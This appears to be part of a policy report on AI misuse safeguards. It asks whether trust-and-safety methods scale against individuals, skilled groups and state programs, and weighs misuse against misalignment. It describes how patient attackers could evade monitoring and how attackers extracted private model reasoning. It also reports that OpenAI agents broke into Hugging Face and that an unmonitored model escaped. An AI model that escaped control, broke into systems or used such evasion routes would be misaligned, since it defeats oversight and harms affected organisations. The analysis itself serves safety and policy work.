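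Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and other dangerous industries improved their safety by learning from accidents. AI companies can't safely learn this way if the first accident could be irreversible. They can partly compensate by using artificial examples and paid testers. They can also learn from failed attempts if they investigate them rather than simply closing the accounts.

Investigators can also learn from plots involving less destructive weapons. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that someone exploring a chemical or explosive attack may be rehearsing for a biological one. A company that looks only for signs of a pandemic could miss the earlier warning. But they stress that the technical steps differ, so a company has to test its safeguards separately for each kind of weapon. Experience with one kind may help investigators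 identify dangerous people who are interested in another, but it may not help a classifier detect their questions.

Working slowly gives an attacker only limited help if he keeps using the same account, because a project that takes 100 sessions gives the monitor 100 chances to detect it whether it lasts a week or two years. But a company that deletes conversations after 30 days can't link new ones to those it has deleted, unless it keeps a record of earlier warning signs. A patient group can also wait until a less protected model becomes capable enough.

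Companies have experience with patient, well-funded opponents. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes its defenses against developers that try to copy its models. In one test, automated attackers tried to recover the model's private reasoning, which is valuable for training a copy. They succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. So a company can make rapid progress against a capable opponent once it knows what to protect. However, OpenAI ran this test itself, and a weapons project may need far fewer answers than a copying campaign.

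### Verdicts for the three kinds of actor

Trust-and-safety practice can scale reasonably well against an unskilled individual using a hosted model with strong safeguards. Greenblatt's calculation fits this person best because he needs so much help. Paid testers had difficulty defeating Anthropic's classifiers, which supports this. But someone has to act on the warning, and in Tumbler Ridge a ban alone wasn't enough. Companies with weak safeguards could also undo much of the benefit by serving the people others refuse.

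Practice built for spam and fraud scales only partly to misuse by a small, skilled group. Aum Shinrikyo had laboratories, yet its anthrax attack failed because of technical mistakes. A similar group might need a model only to correct a few such mistakes, and a project that takes few requests is the most likely to escape notice. Monitoring can slow the group down and may expose it, especially if investigators can link its accounts. Vetting can keep it from using some of the most capable models unless its members have the right credentials. These safeguards are worth having, but nobody has shown that they would reliably stop such a group.

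Practice built for spam and fraud does not scale to a state-backed program, because a state can get new accounts or do without a hosted model altogether. A company may still delay the program by withholding its best models, and its investigators may learn something useful to governments. Hersman and Nelson argue that current safeguards focus too much on an individual trying to start a pandemic and neglect states and terrorist groups. Anthropic designed its biological classifier with novices in mind, which is consistent with this criticism.

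Hersman and Nelson propose joint teams of security-cleared people from companies and governments. Governments have secret intelligence about weapons programs, while companies have records of suspicious users. Combining them could help an investigator who can't tell from a conversation whether a laboratory is developing a vaccine or a weapon. It would also give governments access to some very private conversations, so there would need to be limits on what companies may share.

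### Is misalignment the larger remaining risk?

Greenblatt thinks that, for most researchers, preventing the misuse of hosted models is less valuable than preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend. But he considers his measures against misuse difficult and thought it unclear whether companies would adopt them without being pushed. He doesn't argue that companies will deal with misuse for commercial reasons and leave misalignment as the larger risk.

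Companies have since adopted many similar measures, and Hersman and Nelson think fear of legal liability was probably part of the reason. But liability is a weaker incentive than fraud losses. If a company can pay at most $10 billion in damages, a $100 billion disaster costs it no more than a $10 billion one. It may therefore spend less on prevention than would be best for the public.

There is better evidence that defenses against misaligned AI are inadequate. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California is suing OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that show a "loss of control". Stelling and colleagues had already described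 the industry's safeguards against losing control of AI as "vastly underdeveloped".

This supports more work on misalignment, but it doesn't show which risk is larger, which depends on how likely each kind of catastrophe is and how much harm it would do. Commercial and political pressure now affects misalignment too. After the breach, OpenAI made closer monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, even though the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed. It has also agreed to let four outside organizations assess its models and safeguards.

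Richard Ngo's *Reframing AGI Threat Models* questions the distinction between misuse and misalignment. An AI attacking a power grid for its own reasons would do much the same things as one following a criminal's instructions, and technical work against one danger often helps against the other. OpenAI's framework also notes that monitoring for misuse can limit a misaligned model. But bans, identity checks and police referrals work by stopping a dangerous user, so they would not stop a misaligned model if no such user is involved.
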